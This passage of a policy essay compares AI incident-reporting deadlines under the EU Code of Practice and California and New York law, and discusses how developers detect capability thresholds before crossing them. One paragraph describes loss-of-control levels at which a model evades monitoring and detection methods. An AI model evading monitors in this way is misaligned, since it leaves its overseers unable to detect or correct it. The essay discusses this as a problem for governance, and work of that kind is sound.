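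Using irreversibility as a condition for reporting has two drawbacks. It leaves out incidents that engineers repaired, which can teach other operators a lot because the people who know what happened are still there and the repair is worth copying. Companies also may not know in time whether a disruption is irreversible. They have two days to report such a disruption, and PocketOS's host was still unsure after more than 30 hours.

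Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can follow a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. The Code lists difficulty of reversal among the characteristics that can contribute to a systemic risk, along with speed and the tendency of one failure to set off others, but a danger can be a systemic risk without being hard to reverse. The Code also lists four dangers that developers must always assess, including harmful manipulation.

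This explains how persuasion could be left out of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework but appear in the Code. The Framework excludes a danger if it fails any one of five criteria. The Code treats reversibility as one consideration among several and lists manipulation regardless. The Code's approach is safer for dangers whose reversibility is disputed, because a mistaken judgement about one property doesn't end the assessment.

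### Reporting an incident afterwards

California and New York have passed laws requiring large developers to report serious safety incidents. The two laws set different deadlines, and the European Code sets several of its own.

| Rule | Type of incident | Time to report after discovery |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
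| EU Code of Practice | Serious security breach, such as the theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | A death | 10 days |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

The European deadlines probably reflect how much other people can still do after an incident. Irreversibility alone doesn't explain them, since a death is as permanent as anything in the table but has a longer deadline than a theft. After a theft, other developers can check their own systems for the same weakness, and the authorities can prepare for misuse of the model. California's 24-hour rule follows the same logic, because it applies when someone could still prevent a death.

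All these deadlines start when the company discovers the incident, so they don't make discovery any faster. Anthropic's January break-in went unnoticed for more than half a year, until August. If these laws had applied to it, a 72-hour deadline would have made the report due only 12 days earlier than a 15-day deadline. A duty to keep records and search them regularly would have made a bigger difference.

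Reporting a failure that nobody can undo is still valuable because it can stop the same thing from happening to someone else. In the cost model's terms, a report of one company's irreversible loss gives every other company a better estimate of p. Wildavsky wanted trial and error to produce this kind of learning.

The state laws also have an effect before anything goes wrong. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and can fine them for not following it. But the developer writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the change and explains why. GovAI notes that the laws in California, New York and the EU built on the companies' voluntary frameworks. Companies therefore still mostly decide which failures to block and which to monitor, and the law mainly requires them to disclose those decisions.

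OpenAI's two documents show how much depends on that choice. The document it wrote to satisfy the law covers dangers that could cause $1 billion in losses. To count as severe under the Preparedness Framework, which contains the commitment to halt development, a danger would have to cause at least a couple of hundred times as much damage.

### Finding a threshold before crossing it

A law could go further and require action before a system or a society reaches a point of no return. But people may be able to locate such a point only after passing it.

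It is hard to tell whether even a single model has passed a threshold. OpenAI took 25 days to confirm that Astra had Critical hacking ability after first being unable to rule it out, and Astra had the ability throughout. Anthropic concedes that it can't yet say very specifically in advance which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. When OpenAI can't rule out that a model has passed one, it sometimes treats the threshold as passed, as it did with Astra on August 7.

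A developer can turn that policy into a safety margin. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 100 on some scale, its ability doubles every four months, and a test may underestimate that ability by half. If the developer tests every three months, it has to act at a score of about 30, because a model that scores 30 might be at 60 and could reach 100 just before the next test. With monthly tests, the developer could wait until the score is about 42. More frequent testing therefore lets a developer build a more capable model before it needs expensive safeguards, without increasing the risk of passing 100 before it acts.

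This method may fail for some thresholds because the ability being measured interferes with the measurement. At the highest level for loss of control in OpenAI's governance framework, a model is so stealthy that monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out that it is evading control. A model one level below can already evade several methods of detection. A developer that waits for its monitors to show that a model has reached the highest level may wait indefinitely, so it has to put barriers in place while its tests still work.

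Nobody has an equivalent of the score for society as a whole, because the tipping points in Kulveit and colleagues' argument are unknown. A legislature that limited AI's share of the economy to 40% would be guessing. With too high a limit it would act too late, and with too low a limit it would give up years of benefits for no reason and might lose public support for any limit.

Lawmakers could instead require hospitals, banks and power companies to run the one-day switch-off test every year and report to a regulator how long they took to go back to working without AI. If a bank needed two hours in 2027 and nine days in 2030, the regulator could see that the bank's use of AI was becoming harder to reverse, even if nobody knew where the point of no return was.
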